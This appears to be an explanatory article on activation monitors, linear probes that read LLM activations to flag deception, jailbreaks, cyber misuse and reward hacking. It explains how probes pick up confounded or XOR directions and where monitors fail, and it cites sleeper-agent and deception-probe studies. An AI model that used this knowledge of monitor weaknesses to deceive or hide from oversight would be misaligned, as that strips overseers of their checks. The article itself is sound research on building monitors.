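# Which direction does an activation monitor learn? Choosing among many linearly readable features

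## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean to read a concept off a direction?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and reads the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples of some behaviour, and it then flags numbers that resemble those from the positive examples. Such monitors target requests for help with cyberattacks, jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safety training), cheating on tasks, and deception. The fitting procedure chooses a pattern that sorts the examples correctly, but quite different patterns will often sort them equally well. A monitor built to detect deception can therefore end up detecting something else that accompanied deception in its examples.

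### Activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe one of the smallest such updates, in which a single neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires.

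An activation is the vector of values in the residual stream at a given layer and token position. A 500-token conversation in a 40-layer model produces 20,000 of these vectors. In the middle layers, a token's vector reflects the preceding text as well as the word itself, so the vector at a full stop can differ according to whether the sentence it closes was true. Nobody can see this by looking at the raw numbers, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls activations in that form "opaque to a human reader".

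The builder of a monitor must choose which vectors it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one vector per token from a single layer in the middle of Google's model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses the input to block 26 of Beam, a model made by the AI company Reflection AI, where each vector has 5,120 entries.

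### From a vector to an alarm

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, one whose own weights stay fixed throughout. The simplest kind is linear. It holds one weight for every entry of the activation vector *h*, plus a constant *b*, and computes a score:

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The weights *w* form a vector with the same number of entries as *h*, so they define a direction in the space of possible activations. The dot product *w*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along that direction. Two activations that extend equally far get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. Reading a concept off a direction means only that activations associated with the concept lie further along *w* than activations without it.

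An activation monitor is a probe with a threshold. The probe gives each token a score s, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) often converts to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the scores. The builder chooses a rule for combining the scores across tokens, and the monitor raises an alarm when the result exceeds the threshold. Averaging over the whole text can hide one bad sentence among pages of harmless ones. Taking the highest score avoids that, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm.

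Two methods for finding *w* are common in the literature. Logistic regression finds the *w* and *b* that make the training labels most probable. A difference-of-means probe computes *w* directly by subtracting the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive examples.

The second recipe can work with very little data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers took a question asking whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the model's activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that would not. Anthropic attributed this to salience, meaning how much the activations vary along a feature's direction,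 and left open whether deception that arose without deliberate training would be as salient.

With 5,120 weights and only a few hundred examples, countless choices of *w* classify every training example correctly. Regularization narrows the choice by adding a penalty on large weights to the fitting objective. An L2 penalty grows with the squares of the weights, so it favours many small weights over a few large ones. An L1 penalty grows with their absolute values and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

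Many current monitors are more complex than this. The one Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters and a memory that carries information forward from earlier tokens. But its last step is still a weighted sum plus a constant, computed on features that the earlier steps learned to extract.

### Why developers want them

The main alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge it. This works well but takes a lot of computation, because the second model has to process all the text again. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues reached accuracy comparable to prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues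 measured a 0.6% drop in output on a running service with 64 simultaneous users and one additional graphics processor for the probe. A probe also scores each token as it arrives, so it can interrupt an answer halfway.

Developers often pair the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could miss fewer attacks than the language model alone while sending it fewer than one case in ten.

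By late 2026, these systems were in use outside research. Google DeepMind runs probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues also found them fragile when inputs differ from the training data. Anthropic deploys cascades that start with a probe, according to the digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, and its jailbreak defence *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes a linear probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using probes to catch reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

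The small amount of compute that probes need is a better argument for them than any special access to hidden information. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a frozen model's activations follow entirely from its input (assuming the computation is deterministic), so a classifier with unlimited power and the same input could do at least as well as any probe. The advantage of activations is that they hold information in a form that a very simple classifier can extract.

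### Measuring a monitor

For example, a probe might score fourteen answers from a model, four deceptive and ten honest. The deceptive answers score 2.8, 2.4, 2.1 and 0.7. One honest answer scores 3.5, another scores 1.0, and the other eight score below 0.7.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The deceptive answer scores higher in 35 of the 40 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 honest answers tend to score higher than deceptive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe that ranks new data correctly gets a high AUROC even if every score has drifted upwards and the old threshold no longer works.

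Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. It is the mean of the true positive rate (the share of deceptive answers that the monitor flags) and the true negative rate (the share of honest answers that it does not flag). A threshold of 1.5 catches three of the four deceptive answers and wrongly flags one of the ten honest ones, so balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825. Plain accuracy is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

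Operators usually decide how many false alarms they can accept, then measure the true positive rate at that false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 10%, the example probe catches 75% of the deceptive answers. A 5% limit allows no false alarms among the ten honest answers, so the threshold has to rise to 3.5, where the probe catches none of the deceptive answers.

This also happens outside toy examples. Gao trained a monitor to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The AUROC was 0.922, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms the monitor caught none of the 38 positive cases. Gao calls the sample too small because it fell short of the minimum of 40 set in advance, but a shortfall of two cases is unlikely to explain missing all 38. Alfano and colleagues' monitor did much better, though its results still depended heavily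 on the allowed false-alarm rate. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and 65.0% at a threshold meant for 1%.

A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and an agent takes ten independent steps, Gao calculates that 40% of harmless tasks will set it off.

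### Readable, used and tracked

Suppose a linear probe separates deceptive from honest answers with 95% accuracy. People draw at least three conclusions from results like that, and each conclusion requires different evidence.

To say that deception is linearly readable means that some linear probe can classify it accurately from the activations. This is a claim about what information the activations hold and how simply a classifier can extract it. High accuracy supports the claim, provided that the probe can't rely on some other feature that correlates with deception in the test data.

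A probe's accuracy does not establish the stronger conclusion that the model uses the feature, so that its later behaviour depends on it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when the experimenters had distributed it through the data as random noise, unrelated to the model's task. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers have nonetheless taken good probe performance as evidence of how a model does its task. Intervention provides better evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from a model that plays the board game Othello: researchers can alter the activation pattern that a probe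 associates with a black tile on square e4 and check whether the model's moves change accordingly.

For a monitor, the most important conclusion is that this particular *w* tracks deception, so that its score rises and falls with deception on inputs unlike the training examples. This doesn't follow from the other two conclusions, because the fitted direction could track something else even if deception were perfectly readable and the model relied on it constantly. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the feature, as long as the probe tracks it reliably.

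### Two features, one set of labels

Suppose a developer collects deceptive answers in the easiest way, by instructing the model to lie in half of the conversations and answer honestly in the other half, and the model always obeys. "Deceptive" and "told to lie" then fit the labels equally well, because they are true of exactly the same answers. Being told to lie is a confounder here, meaning a feature that correlates with the target label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

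An activation with two entries is enough to show the consequence. The first entry is 1 if the prompt told the model to lie and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the answer is deceptive and 0 otherwise. The three probes below all have *b* = −1 and raise an alert when their score is above zero.

| Case | Activation | *w* = (2, 0) | *w* = (0, 2) | *w* = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: honest, no order to lie | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
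| Training: deceptive, ordered to lie | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| New: deceptive, no order to lie | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| New: honest, ordered to lie | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

All three probes have an AUROC of 1 on the training data. On the two new cases, the probe with *w* = (0, 2) still has an AUROC of 1, the mixed probe drops to 0.5, and the probe with *w* = (2, 0) drops to 0. This last probe misses the case where the model lies without being told to, which is what a deception monitor is meant to catch, and flags the case where the model refuses an order to lie. More training data of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because every new example would have one of the two activations that all three probes already classify correctly.

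Probes make this kind of error in practice. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes trained to flag conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone. One of them flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit." The paper attributes this false positive to signal words: the probe responded to emergency vocabulary even though there was no emergency.

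Real activations have thousands of entries and far more than two candidate features. The conversation's topic, its tone and the length of the answer may all correlate with the label. Logical combinations of unrelated features may also correlate with it. One example is an XOR feature, which is true when exactly one of two other features is true. A linear probe can often read XOR features too.

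## Why are so many combinations of features linearly readable?

Some combinations come free. Suppose one probe can read feature *a* and another can read feature *b*, where each feature is 1 when true and 0 when false. The sum of two linear scores is also a linear score, and the choice of constant decides whether it reads AND (both features are true) or OR (at least one is true):

| *a* | *b* | AND: *a* + *b* − 1.5 | OR: *a* + *b* − 0.5 | XOR: *a* + *b* − 2*ab* − 0.5 |
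|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

A linear probe cannot compute XOR from *a* and *b* alone. For any score of the form *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, the two cases where XOR is true have the same total score as the two cases where it is false, so no choice of weights can make both scores in the first pair positive and both in the second negative. Such a probe gets at most three of the four cases right. An OR probe reaches that limit, so an XOR probe has to beat 75% accuracy on balanced data.

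The last column of the table works because it uses a third number, the product *ab*, which is 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can read XOR perfectly only if the activations have a direction that supplies this number or something equivalent.

Even the AND and OR of two linearly readable features are guaranteed to be linearly readable only if each feature's values form two tight clusters. For example, let *a* mean *x* > 0.5 and *b* mean *y* > 0.5, with *x* and *y* spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear probe can read either feature perfectly, but no straight line separates the quarter of the square where both are true from the rest. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a stricter definition of linear representation, in which the readout must be close to 0 or 1.

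There is a simple test for whether the extra direction exists. Write *h*₁₀ for the mean activation when *a* is true and *b* is false, and so on for the other cases, and compute

δ = *h*₁₁ − *h*₁₀ − *h*₀₁ + *h*₀₀

If *a* adds the same vector to the activations whether or not *b* is true, δ is zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can improve on a constant guess, on logistic loss and similar losses, exactly when the class means differ. When the four cases are equally common, the means of the two XOR classes differ by δ/2. So XOR is readable to some degree whenever the vector that *a* adds depends on *b*. The accuracy depends on how large δ is compared with the scatter of activations along the probe's direction, and in a space of 5,120 dimensions a small δ can be enough.

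### Marks's experiment

In January 2024 the researcher Sam Marks tested the much stronger claim that whenever two features are linearly readable from a language model's activations, so is their XOR, even if the model has no evident use for it. A Google DeepMind researcher had suggested that XORs might be a common pattern in neural networks. Marks found the idea implausible and set out to refute it. One reason for doubt was that probes often work on somewhat unfamiliar data, which would be hard to explain if every feature came with equally strong XORs.

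Another reason was the number of combinations. Twenty features have more than a million XORs, counting those of three or more features. But the limited number of dimensions does not by itself rule out XORs of pairs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear probes can read *m* features from a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m*, provided that at most *k* features are active at once. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. XORs break the condition, because when 10 of 1,000 features are active, 9,900 pairs have exactly one active member. But only 45 pairs have both members active, and a probe that can read *a*, *b* and their product *ab* can also read the XOR of *a* and *b*.

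Marks paired statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", with their negations. In half of these pairs, both statements began with "Alice:", and in the other half, both began with "Bob:". This gave three features: whether the statement began with "Alice:", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took the layer 14 activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop ending each statement, then fitted logistic regressions to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

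The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect. One of these XORs has a natural meaning, because "true" XOR "contains *not*" is equivalent to whether the city really is in the country named. But a linear probe could also read "Alice" XOR "contains *not*", which has no such meaning. Marks got the same result after moving the names to the end of the statements. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

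In a second experiment, Marks centred the negated and plain statements separately, subtracting each group's mean activation from every activation in that group. A linear probe could then no longer tell negated from plain statements, as the theorem in *LEACE* implies, because both groups now had a mean of zero. Probes could still read the XOR of negation with "Alice" and the XOR of negation with truth. Centring subtracts one vector from *h*₁₁ and *h*₀₁ and another from *h*₁₀ and *h*₀₀. Both vectors cancel in the formula for δ, so removing a feature this way leaves its XORs intact.

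As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "contains *not*", since the same word always enters the network as the same vector. The probe for their XOR reached at most 75% accuracy. This suggests that the XOR direction comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

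Some of the control's accuracies were far below 50%, which should not happen when a probe merely fails to learn anything. The cause was the small dataset, with about 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated statements. Suppose it has ten statements about India, five of them true. If the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, the two left for testing are both false, and a probe that learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. The XOR of "Alice" and "contains *not*" has a similar problem. A statement and its negation always have opposite labels, so a probe that memorizes a city's label gets the test statement wrong whenever the pair is split between training and test data. This bias could have lowered the shuffled model's score, but it can't explain the real model's near-perfect scores because it works against the probe. When Marks repeated the banana experiment with 10,000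 inputs as a check, no scores were far below chance.

The more serious challenge is a failed replication. Another researcher used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, added "Alice" or "Bob" to each review, and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Accuracy was above 90% for each feature alone but at most 75% for the XOR at any layer, which a probe could reach by learning OR instead. In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point during training. Both results count against the word "arbitrary" in Marks's claim, though the researcher called the Amazon result preliminary.

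### Where the extra direction could come from

One possibility is that any large network produces XORs by accident. Most networks contain neurons that apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a neuron with random weights of 3 on *a* and −2 on *b* outputs 0 when neither feature is true, 3 for *a* alone, 0 for *b* alone and 1 for both. Its contribution to δ is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. Any neuron whose two weights have opposite signs makes a nonzero contribution, and with random weights that is half of all neurons.

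Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, in their strict sense, if few features are active at once. Two papers, *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) and *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026), study more generally when random layers make inseparable classes separable. Biological neurons also respond to combinations. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex whose estimated dimension, a measure of how many groupings a linear readout can tell apart, reached its maximum. A simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, did not reach the maximum.

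These theorems require that the layer be wide enough and that other features not drown out the pair of interest, which may be why Marks's shuffled model seems to contradict them. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, tested this by passing random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialized ReLU networks in sequence, each of which added its output to its input. Probes could read XORs when the input held many copies of each feature, but not when it held only one. This is probably because copying leaves fewer distinct features for the same number of neurons. Features in transformers are often redundant too, though Roger was unsure whether they are redundant enough.

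XORs could also be useful to the model. If the activations hold *a*, *b* and their XOR along separate directions, later layers can compute any logical function of *a* and *b* with a single linear readout. Early layers have little information about which functions later layers will need, so computing many of them in advance might help.

The best evidence for usefulness comes from truth and negation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each fact in four forms (plain or negated, true or false). A truth direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. Vicidomini then took pairs of statements that differed only in truth, mixed plain and negated pairs together, and looked for the direction along which the differences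 were largest. What Vicidomini calls the polarity direction is the truth direction for plain statements minus the one for negated statements, which is δ for truth and negation. The direction of largest difference had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with a truth direction that works for both kinds of statement, so the XOR is more salient than truth here.

A model has an obvious use for this XOR, which indicates whether the underlying fact holds, but not for "Alice" XOR "contains *not*" or "true" XOR "banana". XORs like these were also much less salient where Marks measured them, as we would expect if they were by-products. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "contains *not*" appeared along the first, "Alice" along the third, and their XOR only from about the sixth onwards.

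Interference is a simple way to get such a by-product. Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads, each of which divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If one head helps to carry both *a* and *b*, it attends less to *a* when *b* is present, so it writes *a* slightly differently. Neurons that respond to both features could have a similar effect, because one feature changes how strongly they react to the other. Either way, δ is no longer zero, even though no part of the model is dedicated to computing the XOR. If interference is the cause, the XOR direction should also be weak, which fits Marks's ranking.

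Marks leaned towards a different explanation, that the XOR of *a* and *b* is readable as a by-product of other features. A trained model computes many useful features, and some will correlate slightly more with the XOR than with *a* or *b* alone, so a probe can add them up. For example, a signal whose averages for the two XOR classes lie 0.3 standard deviations apart classifies 56% of cases correctly on its own. If a probe averages a hundred such signals with independent noise, the classes lie 3 standard deviations apart and accuracy rises to 93%. This explanation fits the shuffled control, because a shuffled model computes no useful features. Marks still found it surprising that the XOR of unrelated features would have enough of these correlates to give near-perfect accuracy.

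Interference and aggregation both predict weak XOR directions that appear only after training, so Marks's results are consistent with either or both. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained only to compute ANDs also made XORs readable, although reading them required larger weights. For someone building a monitor, the practical difference is between directions the model maintains because it needs them, as with truth and negation, and by-products, which are usually weaker.

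### How many directions carry deception?

A single feature can also be readable along many different directions. The usual way to count them is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The method trains a linear classifier with weights *w*, removes the part along *w* from every activation so that the classifier no longer works, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until no linear classifier beats chance. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of directions carried gender in their word vectors. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

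Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied the method to deception. They asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They found about 20 deception directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

For two classes, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that one well-chosen projection removes everything a linear probe can use, because it only has to make the two class means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed this in practice for gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference of the class means achieved what took the iterative method 10 to 15 rounds. We therefore can't conclude that the larger models have nearly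 a hundred separate representations of deception.

The counts differ because a classifier gives more weight to directions with little noise, so its weights usually don't point along the difference of the means. Suppose the means of deceptive and honest answers differ by 3 along one axis and by 1 along another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second axis and gets 87% of cases right. Removing its direction leaves most of the difference along the first axis, where a new classifier gets 69% right, so the iterative method counts two deception directions. Projecting out the difference of the means, (3, 1), would have removed both differences at once. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so part of the rise from 20 directions to nearly 100 may come from the extra dimensions.

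The count does show that many directions at right angles to each other sort the same arguments better than chance. The labels alone therefore don't determine which direction a probe learns, and two probes can both do well using almost unrelated directions. The count also shows that deleting one probe's direction doesn't make deception unreadable. Boxo and colleagues ran the procedure partly to check that their probes detected deception and not some correlated feature. It can't establish that, because "told to argue for a wrong answer" is a confounder in their data, as "told to lie" was in the earlier example, and would produce the same count. The researchers acknowledge that arguments written on request may not capture true deception.

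A count of one can also mislead. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single LEACE projection to erase whether a patient had a chest tube from the vectors of models that process chest X-rays. This worked for the patients as a whole, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with deception if its direction depends on the topic of the conversation. With two topics, the projection removes the average of their deception directions but can leave the difference, which is the XOR of deception and topic. After the projection, a direction that ranks deceptive answers above honest ones on one topic ranks them below honest ones on the other.

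## Which direction does a probe learn when several fit the training data?

Suppose a developer trains a deception probe entirely on English conversations. Let *a* mean that an answer is deceptive and *b* that the conversation is in French. Because *b* is false throughout the training data, the XOR of *a* and *b* is true for exactly the deceptive answers, so it fits the labels as well as *a* does. In French conversations, the XOR is true for exactly the honest answers. If both features are linearly readable, a probe fitted in the usual way learns a mixture of them. The mixture depends on how salient each feature is, and it determines how the probe behaves on French conversations.

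### A case small enough to solve

If true is +1 and false is −1, the XOR of *a* and *b* equals −*ab*, which is *a* when *b* is −1 and −*a* when *b* is +1. Suppose an activation has only two components, *s* × *a* along one direction and *t* × XOR along a perpendicular direction, where *s* and *t* are the saliences of the two features. In training, every deceptive answer is at the point (*s*, *t*) and every honest one is at (−*s*, −*t*).

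Many choices of weights separate these two points. Gradient descent fits a logistic regression by improving the weights in small steps. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with no penalty on large weights, the direction of the weights approaches that of the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. These smallest weights also put the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, a distance called the margin.

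Here the smallest weights satisfy *sw*₁ + *tw*₂ = 1. A vector with a fixed dot product with (*s*, *t*) is shortest when it points the same way as (*s*, *t*), so

*w* = (*s*, *t*) / (*s*² + *t*²)

A difference-of-means probe finds the same direction, because it subtracts (−*s*, −*t*) from (*s*, *t*).

The weights are therefore proportional to the saliences. The score multiplies each weight by the salience again, so the two contributions are proportional to *s*² and *t*². They add up in training and oppose each other once *b* flips:

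training score ∝ *a*(*s*² + *t*²)

score after *b* flips ∝ *a*(*s*² − *t*²)

| Salience of the XOR relative to *a* (*t*/*s*) | Share of the training margin left after *b* flips |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | −60% |

If *a* and the XOR are equally salient, every French answer scores zero and the probe is at chance. If the XOR is half as salient as *a*, every French answer still falls on the correct side of the boundary, but closer to it. If the XOR is twice as salient, the probe gets every French answer wrong.

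A probe can lose 40% of its margin with little loss of accuracy. If the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of the training margin, the probe correctly classifies practically every training case and about 99% of French cases.

The probe's margin shrinks more when several background features change at once. Suppose *k* background features are constant in training, and the XOR of *a* with each of them has salience *t*. If all *k* flip, the score is proportional to *s*² − *kt*². With four such features and *t* = *s*/2, flipping one leaves 75% of the training margin, and flipping all four reduces it to zero.

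In this example, every step of gradient descent from zero weights goes along (*s*, *t*), so the direction is right from the start. In general, Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the final direction shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only roughly halves it. Other fitting methods, such as Adam, can approach a different direction.

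Logistic regression and difference-of-means probes can also disagree on real activations, because logistic regression gives less weight to noisy directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained both kinds of probe on plain statements about cities, then shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each probe's direction while the model judged whether Spanish translations were true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as confidently true, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. The two probes were about equally accurate on the translations.

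### Should every change of setting break a probe?

Marks worried about the case where XORs are as salient as the features they combine. A probe's accuracy should then drop to chance whenever a feature that was constant in training changes. For example, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews should do no better than chance on product reviews. No dataset varies everything a model represents, so every probe would be at risk of this failure.

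XORs of three or more features make the predicted generalization even worse. If all of them are equally salient, flipping any one background feature reverses the sign of exactly half the directions that matched *a* in training, and their contributions cancel those of the other half.

Probes do much better than the prediction that any change of setting reduces them to chance. Marks's own truth probe, trained only on statements that began with "Alice:", worked well on statements that began with "Bob:". In a larger test, *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets that ranged from film reviews to comparisons of numbers. Among probes on the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the test datasets. The best recovered 92.8% on average. This measure makes weak probes look better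 than they are, since guessing recovers half the accuracy of a perfect probe and more than half on harder datasets. Even so, the best result is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher whose suggestion had prompted Marks's experiments, argued that basic features should be more salient than their XORs. If XORs are by-products, they should get weaker as they combine more features. If they are useful, they are probably less useful than the features they combine, so training should devote less of the model's capacity to them. Shah added, and the toy case confirms, that a mixed probe can still classify correctly. When *a* is twice as salient as the XOR, it outweighs the XOR even after *b* flips, and the probe only becomes less confident.

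It also shows why transfer might worsen gradually. If each additional feature in an XOR halves the XOR's salience, each background feature that flips multiplies the remaining margin by 0.6, so two flips leave 36% of the margin and four leave 13%. Four flips no longer cancel the margin completely because an XOR that includes two of the flipped features keeps its sign and helps the probe. This matches the gradual decline Marks described.

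Marks and Shah also disagreed about whether XORs posed a new kind of problem. Marks thought they did, because they can make a probe fail on account of an unrelated feature, even one that never varies in training. Shah replied that the XOR correlates with the target in training but not elsewhere, so this is an ordinary spurious correlation. Marks accepted that description but saw a practical difference, since a developer can balance a dataset for the word "China" but can hardly balance it for every logical combination of features.

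Shah is right that the XOR is a confounder and misdirects the probe in the same way as any other. Marks is right that a developer looking for suspicious correlations would be unlikely to think of "deceptive XOR French". But the developer doesn't need to list the combinations. If half of the training conversations are in French, and honest and deceptive answers are equally common in both languages, the XOR matches the label only half the time and the smallest-weight probe ignores it. The developer still has to make the background features vary independently of the label and of one another, which is demanding, but there are far fewer features than combinations of them.

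How salient the misleading directions are and how many of them flip together are still empirical questions. Shah's optimism looks justified for most background features, at least when few of them change, but negation is an exception.

### Truth and negation

Marks's truth probe transferred from "Alice" to "Bob", but a probe trained on plain statements did poorly on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had reported the same failure in an earlier truth probe. They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlated with truth only in its training data.

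Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic mean + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P

where *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector **t**_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector **t**_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. Its coefficient, *τp*, is the XOR of truth and negation.

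They fitted the two vectors to LLaMA3-8B's activations for statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. On a topic not used in the fitting, **t**_G classified both plain and negated statements accurately. **t**_P was accurate on plain statements but wrong on nearly all negated ones. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along **t**_G alone. When the researchers added statements joined by "and" or "or", no third direction of similar importance appeared.

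In plain statements *p* is always +1, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them learns **t**_G + **t**_P. In negated statements, true and false differ along **t**_G − **t**_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

(**t**_G + **t**_P)·(**t**_G − **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²

This is the same as the toy formula, but here it holds even if **t**_G and **t**_P are not at right angles. The probe transfers to negated statements when **t**_G is longer than **t**_P, performs at chance when they are equally long, and ranks negated statements backwards when **t**_P is longer.

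All of these outcomes occur in real models. In LLaMA3-8B, the direction learned from plain statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones, so the two lengths must be similar. In the smaller model that Vicidomini studied, the ranking of negated statements was almost perfectly backwards, so **t**_P must be longer. Marks and Tegmark found the whole range within LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Model size also seems to matter, since "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had opposite truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but a shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model. This fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language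 model than on the type of probe.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that this XOR is so salient because it may represent something like close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", whether or not the sentence contains "not". Such associations help a model predict the next word. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. But text probability does not fully explain truth probes, because probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements tend to be false.

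This complicates Shah's argument that basic features are more salient. Association is the XOR of truth and negation, but truth is also the XOR of association and negation, so either can be called the basic feature. Tracking association helps a language model predict text, and a small model may track it more strongly than truth. The most salient feature can therefore be one that was useful for predicting text, even if the developer wanted the probe to learn another.

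Including negated statements in the training data goes a long way towards solving this particular problem. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of plain and negated statements to build a classifier that keeps only an activation's position along **t**_G and along a direction for negation. They compared it with logistic regression, which could use all 4,096 dimensions:

| Test | Classifier using **t**_G | Logistic regression |
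|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Lies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% |

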